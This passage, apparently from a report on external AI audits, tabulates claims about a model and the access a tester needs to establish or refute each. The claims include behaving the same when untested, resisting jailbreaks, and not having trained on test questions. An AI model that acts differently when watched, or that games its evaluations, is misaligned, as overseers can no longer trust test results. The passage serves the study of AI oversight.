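| It answers differently when only the customer's name changes | Establish it | Activations, to find out why |
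| It cannot help with a cyberattack | Only refute it | A version without safeguards, and further training |
| No user can talk it out of its rules | Only refute it | Attacks designed with the weights |
| It behaves the same when nobody is testing it | Only refute it | Records of real use, and activations |
| It is the model that the regulator tested | Refute it or make it more likely | Secure hardware, or inspection of the servers |
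| It never trained on the test questions | Only refute it | The training data |
| A filter, not the model, refused the request | Usually neither | Access to the model and the filter separately |
| The developer knew about a fault before release | Neither | Internal test results and messages |

Some claims in the table would remain uncertain even with deeper access. A tester with the weights could train the model on hacking tasks for a month, see no improvement, and still not know whether a criminal with a better method would succeed.
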